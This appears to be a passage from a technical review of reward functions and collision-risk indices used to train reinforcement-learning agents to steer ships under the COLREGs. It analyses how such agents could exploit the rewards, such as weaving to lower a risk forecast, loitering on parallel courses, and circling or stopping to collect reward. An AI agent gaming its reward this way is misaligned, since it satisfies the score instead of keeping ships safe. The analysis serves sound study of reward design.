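| Closest point (DCPA and TCPA) | 0.3 | 1 if the target ship will pass within 320 m and is already that close | 0 if it will pass 1,500 m off or is still 1,500 m away |
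| Bearing | 0.2 | 1 from 22.5° to port to 45° to starboard | 0 at 90° to port, or dead astern on the starboard side |
| Distance | 0.3 | 1 within 8 ship lengths | 0 beyond 18 ship lengths |
| Approach | 0.2 | 1 if the target ship is heading straight for the own ship | −1 if it is heading straight away |

The closest-point part multiplies its two grades, so a low grade for either distance or time lowers it. This avoids the fault in the older fuzzy sums, where a small passing distance could make up for a closest point more than an hour away. But the index also adds three parts that do not depend on the closest point.

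The bearing part is lopsided, and this is how the agent can learn to turn the right way in a head-on meeting. With the target ship dead ahead, the bearing grade is 1. If the own ship turns 40 degrees to port, the target ship ends up 40 degrees to starboard, and the grade is still 1. If she turns 40 degrees to starboard, the target ship ends up 40 degrees to port, and the grade falls to (50/67.5)² = 0.55. The other parts come out the same for both turns, so the starboard turn lowers the index by 0.09 more. No line of the program mentions Rule 14. (As printed, the port-side formula climbs again beyond 90 degrees, because the square of a negative number is positive. A ship on the port quarter could then score as high as one dead ahead. This is probably a slip in the formula, but anyone who copies it should check.)

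The approach part is the target ship's speed towards the own ship divided by the target ship's total speed. It is high when the own ship is just ahead of the target ship's bow and negative when the own ship is behind its stern. The two positions can differ by up to 0.4 on the index, which strongly favours passing astern, in line with Rule 15. Taking the maximum with zero prevents negative grades from turning the penalty into a bonus.

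In a smaller version of the earlier crossing, the target ship is 1,000 metres away, 53 degrees to starboard, and the own ship will pass 141 metres from it. The closest-point part contributes 0.13, the bearing part 0.18 and the approach part 0.16. The index is therefore 0.46, plus up to 0.3 for distance, depending on the own ship's length. The predicted passing distance and time, which most of the older indices relied on, account for just over a quarter of the 0.46.

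The index enters the reward through a penalty of 10 times the CRI, added up over all target ships in range:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{path}} + (1-\lambda)\left(r_{\text{static}} - 10\sum_i \text{CRI}_i\right) + r_{\text{exists}}$$

*r*path rewards speed along the path and closeness to it, *r*static penalizes being near land, and *r*exists is a small fixed penalty for every step. The factor λ balances following the path against avoiding obstacles. In a collision, a fixed penalty replaces the whole expression.

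The agent's inputs are coarser than its penalty. A program sorts the sensor readings into nine sectors and gives the agent a distance for each sector and the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle there. If two ships are in the same sector, the reward penalizes the agent for both, but the agent gets the velocity of only one. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information and suggest a different type of network as a remedy.

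### Changes after watching the agent

Several parts of this formula fix problems in earlier versions. For the distance part, Larsen and colleagues first took the upper limit from a 1980 model by Davis and colleagues, which reaches 4.4 times as far at 19 degrees to starboard as in the opposite direction. With this limit, the agent could approach some ships in crowded water without a large enough penalty, so the researchers replaced it with 18 ship lengths in every direction. They also cut the lower limit from the usual 12 ship lengths to 8 because of the smaller scale. In tests, the agent still behaved correctly in head-on meetings as long as the bearing part had enough weight.

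The original index used only the closest point, distance and bearing. The researchers added the approach part when they realized that the agent had to be deterred from crossing ahead of other ships. They chose a ratio of speeds so that differences in speed between target ships would not distort the penalty. But the ratio treats fast and slow ships alike, and the researchers acknowledge that a fast ship is more dangerous when the own ship crosses its bow.

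The researchers also changed the weights. The starting values came from earlier papers and emphasised DCPA and TCPA. To get the behaviour they wanted, they had to shift weight to bearing, distance and approach, which together ended up with 0.7 of the total. They preferred the squared curve to a smoother sine-shaped one because the sine curve gave high grades over such a wide range that it outweighed the other parts. The steeper curve improved learning.

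All of these changes make sense for training a ship, but they also make the finished index partly a description of good steering. A high value can mean that a collision is likely, or that the own ship is on the wrong side of another vessel. Nobody checked the revised formula against expert judgements or accident records, so the case for using it to measure danger rests on the older indices, which differ from it.

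### How the supply ship performed

The agent trained for 6 million steps. By the end, it avoided nearly all collisions and completed its whole path. It got perfect scores in the three two-ship tests, which covered a head-on meeting, a crossing from starboard and a crossing from port. Each test had 100 episodes, and the researchers varied the angles by up to 5 degrees in each one.

A hundred successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 3 percent, even among encounters that closely resemble the test. The researchers did not test overtaking separately. They also did not report results for an agent trained without the index, so the tests cannot show how much of the good behaviour came from the index.

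They also tested the agent in three simulated parts of the Trondheim Fjord in Norway, with real terrain and recorded ship traffic. These were a 12-kilometre crossing through larger ships, a narrow entrance with heavy two-way traffic, and an archipelago of hundreds of small islands. The agent found its way through all three, and the 2021 paper gives examples of rule-abiding manoeuvres. In the 2022 journal version, with Amalie Heiberg as first author, Larsen and colleagues state that they did not assess COLREGs compliance in these waters, so the evidence that an agent can learn the rules from a risk index comes from encounters with one other ship.

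### The larger of two risks for a tanker

Waltz and Okhrin built their index for a tanker that travels at about 14 knots and can only steer, not slow down. Around the tanker lies a ship domain that reaches 960 metres ahead and to starboard, and 320 metres astern and to port. If the midpoint of a target ship is inside the domain, the collision risk (CR) is 1. Otherwise, it is the larger of two numbers:

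$$\text{CR} = \max(\text{CR}_{\text{CPA}},\; \text{CR}_{\text{ED}})$$

$$\text{CR}_{\text{CPA}} = 0.1^{\,(\text{DCPA}' + k\,|\text{TCPA}|)/3704}, \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{ED}} = e^{-(d-D)/1111.2}$$

Distances are in metres and times in seconds, and 3,704 metres is 2 nautical miles. DCPA′ is the passing distance measured from the edge of the domain instead of from the ship. The constant *k* is 1.5 before the closest point and 20 after it. A target ship on a collision course therefore scores 0.1 with 41 minutes to go and 0.5 with 12 minutes to go. Three minutes after the closest point, its score is back to about 0.1.

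The other number depends only on the present distance *d* and the reach *D* of the domain in that direction. It is 1 at the domain's edge and 0.37 at 0.6 miles beyond it. Waltz and Okhrin added it because when two ships are close together on nearly the same course, their closest point of approach can be far in the future or past until one of them turns slightly.

Like Kearon's index, this one adds a time to a distance at a fixed rate, here 1.5 metres for every second. The researchers set the constants for this tanker and say a different vessel would need other values. A designer could also adjust them to make the agent more or less cautious.

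The next table shows the formula's scores just after the turn in the crossing from the first example. The target ship comes from starboard at 10 knots, starting 5 miles away.

| Turn to starboard | DCPA (nautical miles) | Own ship passes | Collision risk | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.71 | ahead | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 10° | 0.27 | ahead | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 16.3° | 0 | collision | 0.35 | 0.59 |
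| 37° | 0.89 | astern | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 60° | 1.86 | astern | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The collision course gets the highest score and the largest turn gets the lowest, as they should. But holding course and passing ahead gets the same score as turning 37 degrees and passing astern, although Rule 15 favours the turn.

The formula has a factor that should separate these two cases. If the own ship will be within 30 degrees of the target ship's bow at the closest point, the program multiplies DCPA′ by

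$$f = 1.2 - 5^{-\alpha/30^\circ}$$

where α is the angle off the bow. A passage straight across the bow then counts as only a fifth of its true distance. But when two ships move at equal speed and the own ship passes ahead, α at the closest point is half the angle between their courses. In the example the courses differ by 90 degrees, so α is 45 degrees and the factor does nothing. At equal speeds it can only apply when the courses differ by less than 60 degrees, and Waltz and Okhrin classify an encounter as a crossing only when they differ by at least 67.5. The factor can still matter when the own ship is much faster, for example when she overtakes and cuts across the other ship's bow. In ordinary crossings between ships of similar speed, it has almost no effect.

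### The tanker's reward

The tanker's reward has five terms, which the program multiplies by fixed weights and adds together at every step.

| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | metres gained towards the goal, divided by 20, minus 1 | 0.008 |
| Heading | 0 when pointing at the goal, down to −1 when pointing away | 0.325 |
| Collision risk | −√CR for each target ship, or −10 for one inside the domain | 0.293 |
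| Traffic rules | −1 for each head-on or starboard-crossing ship if the tanker is turning to port | 0.325 |
| Comfort | −1 for moving the rudder when no ship has a risk above 0.2 | 0.049 |

The square root makes the agent respond earlier. The penalty for a distant ship with a risk of 0.04 is 0.2 instead of 0.04, while the penalty for a ship at the edge of the domain is 1 either way. Earlier designers had used the risk itself, and Waltz and Okhrin found that the square root encouraged more foresight. The penalty jumps from 1 to 10 when a target ship enters the domain.

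The rules penalty stops once the ships have passed their closest point. It depends on which way the tanker is turning, because a large ship may keep swinging to port for several steps after the rudder has moved to starboard. Earlier researchers used the rudder angle, which can indicate the wrong direction during that delay.

These terms often conflict. Suppose the goal in the example lies straight ahead. A turn of 60 degrees then adds a penalty of 0.108 per step for pointing away from the goal but reduces the risk penalty by only 0.050. The comfort penalty also applies, since the risk on the present course is just below 0.2. The turn can increase the total reward only by reducing penalties later in the encounter, so the agent has to learn to estimate them.

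Waltz and Okhrin chose the weights by trying many combinations, and they report that they found many of the other parameters by experiment. As with the supply ship, the published reward is the one that produced good steering. Unlike the supply ship's agent, the tanker's agent also receives the risk score as an input. It gets the score and the type of encounter for every target ship, in order of increasing risk. Any error in the formula can therefore affect both the agent's input and the goals it learns.

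### Around the Clock and the Imazu problems

Waltz and Okhrin devised 24 tests, called Around the Clock, each with one target ship approaching from a different direction. Both ships would reach the same point after 25 minutes if neither steered. The agent reached its goal in all 24 tests, and no target ship entered its domain. In the last test, it steered straight for nearly half an hour after the danger had passed. In two others, it swung the rudder widely back and forth, which the researchers consider realistic because each voyage lasts more than an hour.

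The Imazu problems are a standard set of encounters from a 1987 Japanese thesis, and 18 of them involve several ships. The agent again reached every goal without a collision. It turned to starboard for head-on ships and for ships crossing from starboard, but in five problems it also made a large loop to starboard before continuing.

For comparison, the researchers ran two conventional planning methods on the same tests. One used an artificial potential field, in which the goal attracts the ship and other vessels repel it, and the other used velocity obstacles. Both avoided collisions in all 24 Around the Clock tests. In the Imazu problems, the potential field method led to collisions in at least two cases where a pair of target ships were close together. The velocity obstacle method generally gave short, safe paths, but it sometimes took the ship across another vessel's bow, which the agent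 never did. The agent also had a harder task, because it had to move a rudder and wait for a heavy ship to respond, while the other methods set the heading directly.

The researchers credit the bow-crossing factor for the agent's good record. The geometry makes this doubtful for most crossings, and they do not report a test without the factor. The penalty for turning to port may have contributed more, since it encourages the agent to turn to starboard, towards the other ship's stern.

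All these target ships sailed in straight lines. In two further tests, with four and eight ships, the same trained agent steered every vessel. All of them turned right and reached their goals, although in training the agent had never met more than three target ships or one that changed course. This is good evidence that the policy does not depend on target ships holding their course. But copies of one policy all turn the same way, and a ship that turned left would be a harder test. The researchers repeated the training 15 times to check that the return rose reliably, but all the published manoeuvres come from the agent trained in a single run.

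### The two designs side by side

| | Supply ship (Larsen and colleagues) | Tanker (Waltz and Okhrin) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the index | weighted sum of four | larger of two |
| Several target ships | penalties added | penalties added |
| Shape of the index | squared curves with flat ends | exponential curves that never quite reach zero |
| Penalty | 10 × CRI | square root of CR |
| Traffic rules | inside the index | mainly a separate penalty |
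| Collision | contact with a ship or obstacle | target ship's midpoint inside the domain |
| After a collision in training | episode ends | episode continues |
| Other endings | end of path, 3,500 steps, or total reward below −10,000 | goal reached or 1,500 steps |
| Index among the agent's inputs | no | yes |

The supply ship's index is a sum, so reducing any part lowers the penalty. Its agent can gain by changing the bearing of a target ship even if the predicted passing distance stays the same. The tanker's index is a maximum, so only the larger number counts. While the tanker is far from a target ship, the closest-point number is usually the larger, so the agent gains nothing from extra distance unless it also changes the closest point.

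Neither penalty is entirely smooth. By the printed formula, the supply ship's curves have a small jump when a target ship passes more than 320 metres away. The time grade jumps to 1 just after the closest point, so the penalty rises after the danger has started to fall. The tanker's curves are smoother, but its penalties for port turns, rudder movements and entering the domain switch on and off.

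The two simulations also define "collision" differently. A target ship that passes 900 metres off the tanker's starboard bow would count as a collision, while a supply ship in the other simulation could pass much closer and still record a success. The tanker's clean record therefore met a stricter standard, at least for distance.

Larsen and colleagues end an episode at a collision, so no further penalties follow. Waltz and Okhrin continue the episode, and the agent receives a penalty at every step until the target ship has left the domain. Neither design has a safety filter, a separate program that can overrule a dangerous action, so safety during the voyage depends on what the agent has learned from the reward.

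### Ship rewards since 2022

Later designers changed how they treated collisions and measured danger. *Aeolus Ocean* (Vekinis and Perantonis, 2023) trained a simulated motorboat about 8 metres long among waves, islands and other learning boats. An episode continues through a collision and ends only when the boat has spent more than 1,500 time steps (about half a minute) in contact with land or another vessel. This rule lies between ending the episode at once and ignoring the collision.

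Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, left the closest point out of the reward altogether. Their domain reaches 6.4 ship lengths ahead, 3.2 to starboard, and 1.6 astern and to port. The danger from a target ship is 0 at the edge and rises to 1 at the own ship's position. The penalty also depends on whether the danger is rising:

$$r = \begin{cases} -0.5\,c - 0.1 & \text{if the danger } c \text{ is steady or falling} \\ -1.0\,c - 0.5 & \text{if it is rising} \end{cases}$$

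With the danger at 0.4, the agent's penalty is 0.9 per step while the target ship is getting closer and 0.3 once it stops getting closer. The penalty therefore drops as soon as an avoiding turn takes effect, even though the ships are still close. But the lower penalty also applies when a target ship keeps a constant position inside the domain.

DCPA and TCPA remain among the agent's inputs, so it can still learn to act before a target ship enters the domain. In Yoshioka and Hashimoto's experiments, the agent kept other ships out of the domain. They also split the network that estimates future rewards into one part for the destination and one for each target ship. A person can then see which ship accounts for most of the expected penalty, which a single total would not show.

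The rewards from 2025 and 2026 described so far do not share a formula, and they are too few to show what most designers now do. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control* still uses DCPA and TCPA, while *JaxNaviSim* penalises a lack of clearance and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* relies on traffic-rule checks.

*IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) is the most detailed example of a reward that does without a general risk index. At each step, the agent receives

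$$r_t = r_{\text{yaw}} + r_{\text{dist}} + r_{\text{reg}} + r_{\text{prox}}$$

The heading term *r*yaw is the cosine of the angle between the ship's heading and the direction of its destination, and *r*dist rewards progress. The proximity term *r*prox is zero until another vessel comes closer than a minimum distance, then grows in proportion to the shortfall. None of these terms uses a predicted closest point of approach.

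The rules term *r*reg applies when another vessel enters an oval domain around the ship. The program classifies the encounter as head-on, crossing, overtaking or parallel, and separates crossings where the own ship must give way from those where it should hold course. Each type has its own reward or penalty. This makes the designer's interpretation of the rules easier to find than in the supply ship's index, where it is spread over the bearing and approach parts. But the agent's incentives now depend on the classification, which could change after a small turn if the encounter is near the boundary between two types.

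The agent also now begins training alone, instead of with the full range of traffic, and meets more vessels, more varied encounters and stronger disturbances as its performance improves. Several vessels share one policy, which has a memory of earlier observations because each ship's sensors give only a partial view.

A voyage ends with a reward of 1 for arrival, −1 for a collision or for leaving the navigable area, and −0.6 for running out of time. These amounts are small compared with the terms that apply at every step. By the formula, the agent earns as much for a single step pointing straight at the destination as for reaching it. The COLREGs are one term in the reward sum, so a large enough gain in the other terms can outweigh them, although the paper's introduction describes them as hard constraints.

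## Manoeuvres that lower the score but not the danger

A risk index depends on the ships' positions, headings and speeds at one moment. A ship can change her heading within a minute or so, but her distance from another ship miles away changes much more slowly. An agent can therefore lower its score almost at once by turning, but the lower score is only justified if it then completes the manoeuvre. Other gaps between score and danger come from the way a formula combines its inputs. Most of the gaps below are derived, meaning they follow from a published formula by arithmetic. A few are observed, meaning researchers saw a trained ship behave that way.

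### A turn changes the forecast first

Suppose two ships meet head-on, 6 nautical miles apart, each moving at 7.42 metres per second (14.4 knots), the speed of Waltz and Okhrin's tanker. If the own ship turns by an angle θ, the relative velocity swings by half that angle. With *R* for the distance and *v* for the speed of each ship, this gives

$$\text{DCPA} = R\,\sin(\theta/2), \qquad \text{TCPA} = \frac{R}{2v}$$

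TCPA stays at 12.5 minutes however far she turns, but DCPA rises quickly. The last column gives the tanker's collision risk, calculated from the published formula.

| Turn to starboard | DCPA (metres) | Sideways distance gained after one minute (metres) | Collision risk just after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5° | 485 | 39 | 0.45 |
| 10° | 968 | 77 | 0.33 |
| 20° | 1,930 | 152 | 0.18 |
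| 30° | 2,876 | 223 | 0.10 |

Just after a 10-degree turn, the ships are still 6 miles apart and the own ship is directly in the other's path. The 968 metres is a forecast that holds only if the own ship stays on the new heading for the whole 12.5 minutes. If it returns to its old course after one minute, it has gained 77 metres, and its collision risk is then 0.53, slightly higher than before the turn.

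This early drop in the score is useful in training. Without it, the agent would have to wait about 250 steps to learn whether the turn was good. In the tanker's reward, a 10-degree turn cuts the risk penalty by 0.038 per step and adds a penalty of 0.018 for pointing away from the goal, so the turn raises the reward immediately.

The risk score can fall while the danger remains if the agent doesn't hold its turn. A ship that swings 10 degrees to one side and then 10 degrees to the other has a comfortable DCPA most of the time, yet it stays close to the collision course. This would lower the total risk penalty for a while. But a ship that holds the turn gets the same reduction and also avoids the much larger penalty for letting the target ship into its domain. Weaving could earn more reward overall only if another part of the reward discouraged holding the turn, such as a term for staying close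 to a planned path.

The drop in the score also shrinks as the ships approach each other. At one mile, a 10-degree turn gives a DCPA of only 161 metres, which is inside the tanker's domain, so the closest-point part of the score doesn't fall. The index would then be correctly high, but perhaps too late for a heavy ship to get clear. This exploit is derived, and neither Waltz and Okhrin nor Larsen and colleagues report a trained ship that used it.

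Some evidence suggests that relying on a forecast from the present velocity is risky. *Sim2Sea* (2026), a study of navigation in congested waters, compared a learned controller with a planner that picks headings from velocity obstacles. The planner found short paths but succeeded less often, which the paper attributes to ignoring the ship's dynamics and the delay before the controls take effect. The planner was not a trained agent, so this is evidence about the forecast and not about reward hacking.

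The forecast can also fail because the other ship turns. Hart, Waltz and Okhrin (2023), in *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance*, trained a network to predict the paths of obstacles that wander randomly or weave from side to side, and calculated DCPA and TCPA from the predicted paths. An agent given these estimates among its inputs had about half as many collisions as a conventional agent. The method depends on obstacles behaving much as they did during the network's training. It also predicts only the obstacles' movements, not whether the agent will hold its own turn.

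### Ships on parallel courses

Two tankers steam side by side, 600 metres apart, both at 7.42 metres per second. Their relative velocity is zero, so the time to their closest point of approach (TCPA) has no finite value, and a formula based only on that point registers no approaching danger. If one tanker then turns 10 degrees towards the other, the gap between them starts to close.

$$|\mathbf{v}| = 2\times 7.42\times\sin 5^\circ = 1.29\ \text{m/s}$$

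$$\text{DCPA} = 600\,\sin 5^\circ = 52\ \text{m}, \qquad \text{TCPA} = \frac{600\,\cos 5^\circ}{1.29} = 462\ \text{s}$$

The forecast is now a DCPA of 52 metres in under 8 minutes. Nearly all of that distance lies along the length of the ships, and each hull is 320 metres long, so the ships would collide side to side before they reached the closest point.

The closest-point part of the tanker's index is almost zero while the courses are parallel. After a 1-degree turn inwards it is only 0.01, because the closest point is still 77 minutes away. After a 10-degree turn it is 0.65. The danger existed before the turn, since the ships were always one small rudder movement away from a collision course. An agent whose only risk penalty used the closest point could travel beside another ship for the whole voyage and receive almost no penalty for it.

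Waltz and Okhrin added the distance part of their index to close this gap. It gives 0.78 when the other tanker is 600 metres to port and 1 when the tanker is 600 metres to starboard, because the domain reaches further on that side. At one mile to port, the distance part gives 0.25, close to the 0.26 that the closest-point part would give after a 10-degree turn inwards. The correction is therefore about the right size at that range, at least for this tanker.

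They had to close the same gap in the training traffic. Their program places target ships using four standard types of encounter, none of which produces a ship on a similar course that isn't being overtaken. They added a fifth type, with courses up to 67.5 degrees apart, and found it crucial. Without it, the agent might have had very little practice with parallel ships, even with a good score for them.

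The parallel-course gap in a closest-point penalty is derived, and the closest case observed comes from the artificial potential field, one of the two conventional planners in the same study. In the first four Around the Clock tests, this planner steered parallel to the target ship because the pull of the goal and the push from the ship balanced. It also often got stuck beside other ships in the Imazu problems. The planner was not trained, but a reward that combines progress towards a goal with a penalty for closeness contains the same two influences. A learning agent has a better chance of escaping because it estimates future rewards and can accept a short-term loss.

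### How closing speed cancels out

Relative speed cancels out of the TCPA grade in the supply ship's index, because Larsen and colleagues also set the limits of that grade in proportion to time. The index therefore only appears to give a higher score when less time is left.

Along the relative track, the distance from the target ship to the closest point is √(*R*² − DCPA²), by Pythagoras. Dividing by the relative speed *v*R gives the time:

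$$\text{TCPA} = \frac{\sqrt{R^2-\text{DCPA}^2}}{v_R}$$

For a DCPA of up to 320 metres, the lower and upper limits of the grade are

$$t_L = \frac{\sqrt{320^2-\text{DCPA}^2}}{v_R}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\sqrt{1500^2-\text{DCPA}^2}}{v_R}$$

Between the limits, the grade is

$$u_{\text{TCPA}} = \left(\frac{t_U-\text{TCPA}}{t_U-t_L}\right)^2$$

Every term in the fraction is divided by *v*R, so it cancels. On a collision course, where DCPA is zero, what remains is

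$$u_{\text{TCPA}} = \left(\frac{1500-R}{1180}\right)^2$$

The time grade is effectively a second distance grade. If a target ship is 900 metres away on a collision course, the own ship has seven and a half minutes to act at a closing speed of 2 metres per second, but only a minute and a half at 10 metres per second. The grade is 0.26 in both cases.

The other parts of the index don't measure speed either. The bearing and distance parts don't use it, and the approach part is a ratio from which the target ship's speed also cancels. If both ships doubled their speed, the whole index would stay the same. For a collision course at 3 miles, the tanker's index does change, from 0.35 at a closing speed of 5 metres per second to 0.70 at 14.8.

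This matters more for the supply ship because its agent controls the thrust. The index does not directly reward slowing down to gain time, and the separate reward for following the path favours speed. Yet in one training example from Larsen and colleagues, a ship slows down and passes astern of another, so the agent had learned to use its speed sensibly in at least that case, although the formulas alone might suggest that it would rush through encounters. Slowing can still raise the return by changing the geometry, for example by letting the target ship cross first. The cancellation is a gap derived from the formulas, and no known accident has been attributed to it.

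A reward can include closing speed and still get it wrong. Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020), in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model of supply ship with an earlier reward. For every sensor ray that hits another ship at distance *x*, the penalty contains the factor

$$e^{(\zeta_v v_y-\zeta_x)\,x}$$

where *v*y is the target ship's speed towards the own ship. For a ship approaching from starboard, the two constants are 0.004 and 0.007. If speed is in metres per second, the exponent turns positive above 1.75, and the penalty then grows with distance instead of shrinking. At an approach speed of 3 metres per second, the penalty per ray is about 67 times as large at 1,000 metres as at 100, even after including the factor that gives avoidance more priority at short range. A nearby ship blocks more rays,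 but this makes up for only part of the difference.

Taken literally, this formula would give an agent a reason to get close to fast ships. The trained agent did avoid other ships, so the program may first convert speeds to a different scale, or the collision penalty of 10,000 may have been enough. This gap is also derived from the formula, but anyone who reuses it should plot the penalty against distance before training.

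### A good bearing can pay for a short distance

The supply ship's index is a weighted sum, so a low grade on one part can make up for a high grade on another. A target ship dead ahead at 18 ship lengths gets 0.2 for bearing and 0 for distance, while one directly to port at 9.8 ship lengths gets 0 for bearing and 0.2 for distance. If the other two parts are the same, the totals are equal. The own ship can therefore let a target ship come almost twice as close without raising the index, by keeping it on the port beam.

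A drop in the approach part can offset an even larger rise elsewhere in the index. Moving from ahead of the target ship to behind its stern can lower the index by 0.4, while the distance part can add at most 0.3. A ship making this move can go from beyond 18 ship lengths to within 8 and still lower its score. Passing close astern is usually safer than passing close ahead, and the designers wanted to encourage it. But the index doesn't account for the target ship slowing suddenly, which would leave a ship close behind with much less room than one further away.

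The tanker's index takes the larger of its two parts, so a good value for one can't offset a bad value for the other. But the closest-point part adds passing distance and time together, counting each second as 1.5 metres. A target ship that will touch the edge of the domain in 20 minutes therefore gets the same score as one that will pass 900 metres outside it in 10 minutes. This rate may be reasonable, but it is the same in open water as it is close to a third ship.

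These particular trades are derived rather than observed, but there is some observed evidence of gaps of this general kind. Larsen and colleagues made the changes to the supply ship's index described earlier because early versions penalised some approaches and bow crossings too little. They don't say how often the early agents made such approaches or crossings, or how close they came to other ships.

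Meyer and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their reward already penalised ships on the starboard side heavily, and a further penalty for approach speed would have made the agent react too strongly to them, so they reduced the weight of speed on that side. Overreaction is safer than underreaction in open water, but it could push a ship towards the shore or into another vessel's path. In both studies, the designers learned that a term that looked sensible could have a quite different effect when added to the others.

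### Why the tanker makes loops to starboard

The clearest odd behaviour in a published ship study is that of a tanker that seems to turn in a loop. In five of the 22 Imazu problems (4, 10, 11, 13 and 16), the agent steering it made what Waltz and Okhrin call a "starboard turn". They probably mean a wide loop, because they list these cases separately from the ordinary ones in which the agent steers right to go around another ship.

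Waltz and Okhrin regard the loop as an advanced manoeuvre. An earlier agent by Sawada and colleagues looped only in problem 4, and they attributed this to its ability to choose any rudder angle. Waltz and Okhrin's agent also looped, with only three rudder commands, which they attribute to their network's efficient use of information. But the agent may loop simply because it can't slow down and the reward penalises port turns.

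The starting positions help to separate these explanations. Courses are in degrees, with the tanker steering 000°.

| Problem | Courses of ships converging from port | Other ships | Port turns penalised at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 045° | none | no |
| 10 | 015° | one crossing from starboard | yes |
| 11 | 090° | one converging from starboard | no |
| 13 | 010° and 045° | one head-on | yes |
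| 16 | 045° and 090° | one crossing from starboard | yes |

A ship converges from port in eight of the 22 problems. The tanker looped in five of those eight and in none of the other 14. The pattern is much the same in the single-ship tests. The agent also used what the researchers call a turning manoeuvre in the first six Around the Clock tests, where the target ship comes from port on a course between 014° and 086°.

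A ship approaching from port is awkward for an agent that prefers to turn to starboard. In problem 4, a 45-degree starboard turn puts the tanker on a course parallel to the target ship's, at the same speed, with the target ship between the tanker and its goal. The tanker can't return to its route until the target ship has moved ahead. A captain could let the target ship pass roughly a mile ahead by cutting the tanker's speed by about 17 percent from the start. The agent can't control the engine, so it can delay the tanker only by taking a longer route. A loop does this without taking the tanker far from its original track.

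Waltz and Okhrin left out engine control to keep the set of actions simple, and note that crews of large tankers generally prefer steering to changing speed. The simulated tanker therefore can't obey the part of Rule 8 of the COLREGs that requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or gain time to assess the situation.

The penalty for port turns explains less than it seems to, because it doesn't apply at the start of problems 4 and 11, or in any of the first six Around the Clock tests. In problem 4, an immediate port turn of 25 degrees would take the tanker about a mile astern of the target ship with no rules penalty.

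A loop also incurs a large heading penalty. The penalty for pointing away from the goal averages half its maximum over a full circle, and it has the same weight as the rules penalty. At the same rate of turn, a full circle therefore adds as much heading penalty as a 180-degree turn to port would add in rules penalty. An agent would be unlikely to loop just to avoid a short port turn.

The penalty might still have an indirect effect. Given the probabilities in the training program, about 55 percent of episodes begin with at least one ship that is head-on or crossing from starboard, and port turns carry an extra penalty in those encounters. The network may have learned to avoid port turns in general, even where no penalty applies. But the type of encounter is one of its inputs, so it had the information to distinguish the penalised encounters from the others.

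There is also a good seamanship argument for the loop. Under Rule 17, a stand-on ship that has to act in a crossing should avoid turning to port for a ship on her own port side. The short port turn in problem 4 would go against this rule, which the reward doesn't include. In problems 4 and 13, the tanker looped without crossing a bow, while the velocity obstacle planner took a shorter route that crossed another ship's bow.

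The loops look like an inefficient but defensible response from an agent that cannot control its engine. They are not a clear case of reward hacking, because the tanker reached its goal and kept every target ship outside its domain. The lack of speed control is the most convincing cause, though the port-turn penalty may have contributed. Retraining the agent with engine control, and separately without the port-turn penalty, would show how much each factor matters, but Waltz and Okhrin report neither experiment.

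The loops could still cause trouble in real traffic. Another crew would easily notice such a large turn, as Rule 8 requires, but they might expect the tanker to settle on a new course and be surprised when it kept turning. This problem can't appear in the tests, because the target ships in them never react.

### Other reports of circling, stopping and weaving

Meyer and colleagues warn that learning agents tend to exploit a reward in any way they can, and give "standing still, going in circles" as examples. They don't report a trained ship that did either. Their argument about standing still is easy to follow, however. If the reward depended only on being close to the planned path, a ship could reach the path, stop, and collect the maximum reward for ever. They therefore multiply closeness by speed along the path:

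$$r_{\text{path}} = \left(\frac{u}{U_{\max}}\cos\tilde\psi + \gamma_r\right)\left(e^{-\gamma_\epsilon|\epsilon|}+\gamma_r\right)-\gamma_r^2$$

Here *u* is the ship's forward speed, ψ̃ is its heading error and ε is its distance from the path. The constant γr keeps the reward from vanishing when one of the factors is zero, but it also leaves a small reward for doing nothing. A ship stopped exactly on the path receives γr per step, compared with 1 + 2γr for one that follows it at full speed. The designers also subtract a small fixed amount at every step, which has to be larger than γr or waiting will still earn a net reward. Larsen and colleagues use the same path term.

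Other designers discourage stopping more directly. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* penalises departures from a nominal speed. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) penalises a ship for leaving a desired range of speeds or straying from the direct path to the goal. These terms discourage stopping and long detours, but they also penalise a ship that slows down for a good reason. They show what the designers wanted to prevent, but are not evidence that any ship had stopped.

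Some rewards could encourage a ship to circle. In *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), both ships receive a bonus if the give-way ship turns right and a penalty otherwise. As printed, the rule doesn't take into account how far the ship turns or whether the turn helps. If the program gives the bonus at every step of an encounter, a ship could collect it repeatedly by continuing to turn right. One of the comparison agents in *Sim2Sea* receives a fixed reward for choosing a COLREGs-compliant action, which could similarly encourage a ship to prolong an encounter.

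The motorboat reward by Vekinis and Perantonis includes an "orbital" term, which rewards the boat when another vessel moves anticlockwise around it on the port side, as happens when two boats meet head-on and pass port to port. But two boats circling each other to port would also meet this condition for as long as they circled. The time penalty is a weak deterrent, since it adds up to only 1 point over a full episode of 10,000 steps. Reaching a waypoint earns 3 points. A separate penalty discourages the boats from circling very close together, but not at a moderate distance. These incentives to circle are derived from the formulas.

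In Around the Clock tests 7 and 8, the trained tanker also swung her rudder back and forth by large amounts, possibly because this went unpenalised for much of the approach. The comfort penalty for moving the rudder applies only when every target ship has a risk of 0.2 or less, and a ship on a collision course exceeds that level from about 29 minutes before the collision. The tanker still passed safely, so the swinging was wasteful but apparently harmless.

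Meyer and colleagues saw their supply ship cross ahead of a target ship when the target approached from more than 45 degrees off the bow. They treat the supply ship as the give-way vessel in every encounter because it is much smaller than the ships it meets, so it should avoid crossing ahead if it can. They defend the crossing because the supply ship passed with a good margin and made no sharp turns. In a narrow channel among the islands of Froan, the same ship met another vessel and then got lost looking for a different route to its goal. The researchers blame the training, in which the ship could always go round an obstacle, and that seems a more likely cause than a fault in the reward.

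| Behaviour | Trained ship that showed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loop to starboard | tanker (Waltz and Okhrin), five Imazu problems | safe, but a long detour |
| Rudder swinging back and forth | the same tanker, two single-ship tests | safe |
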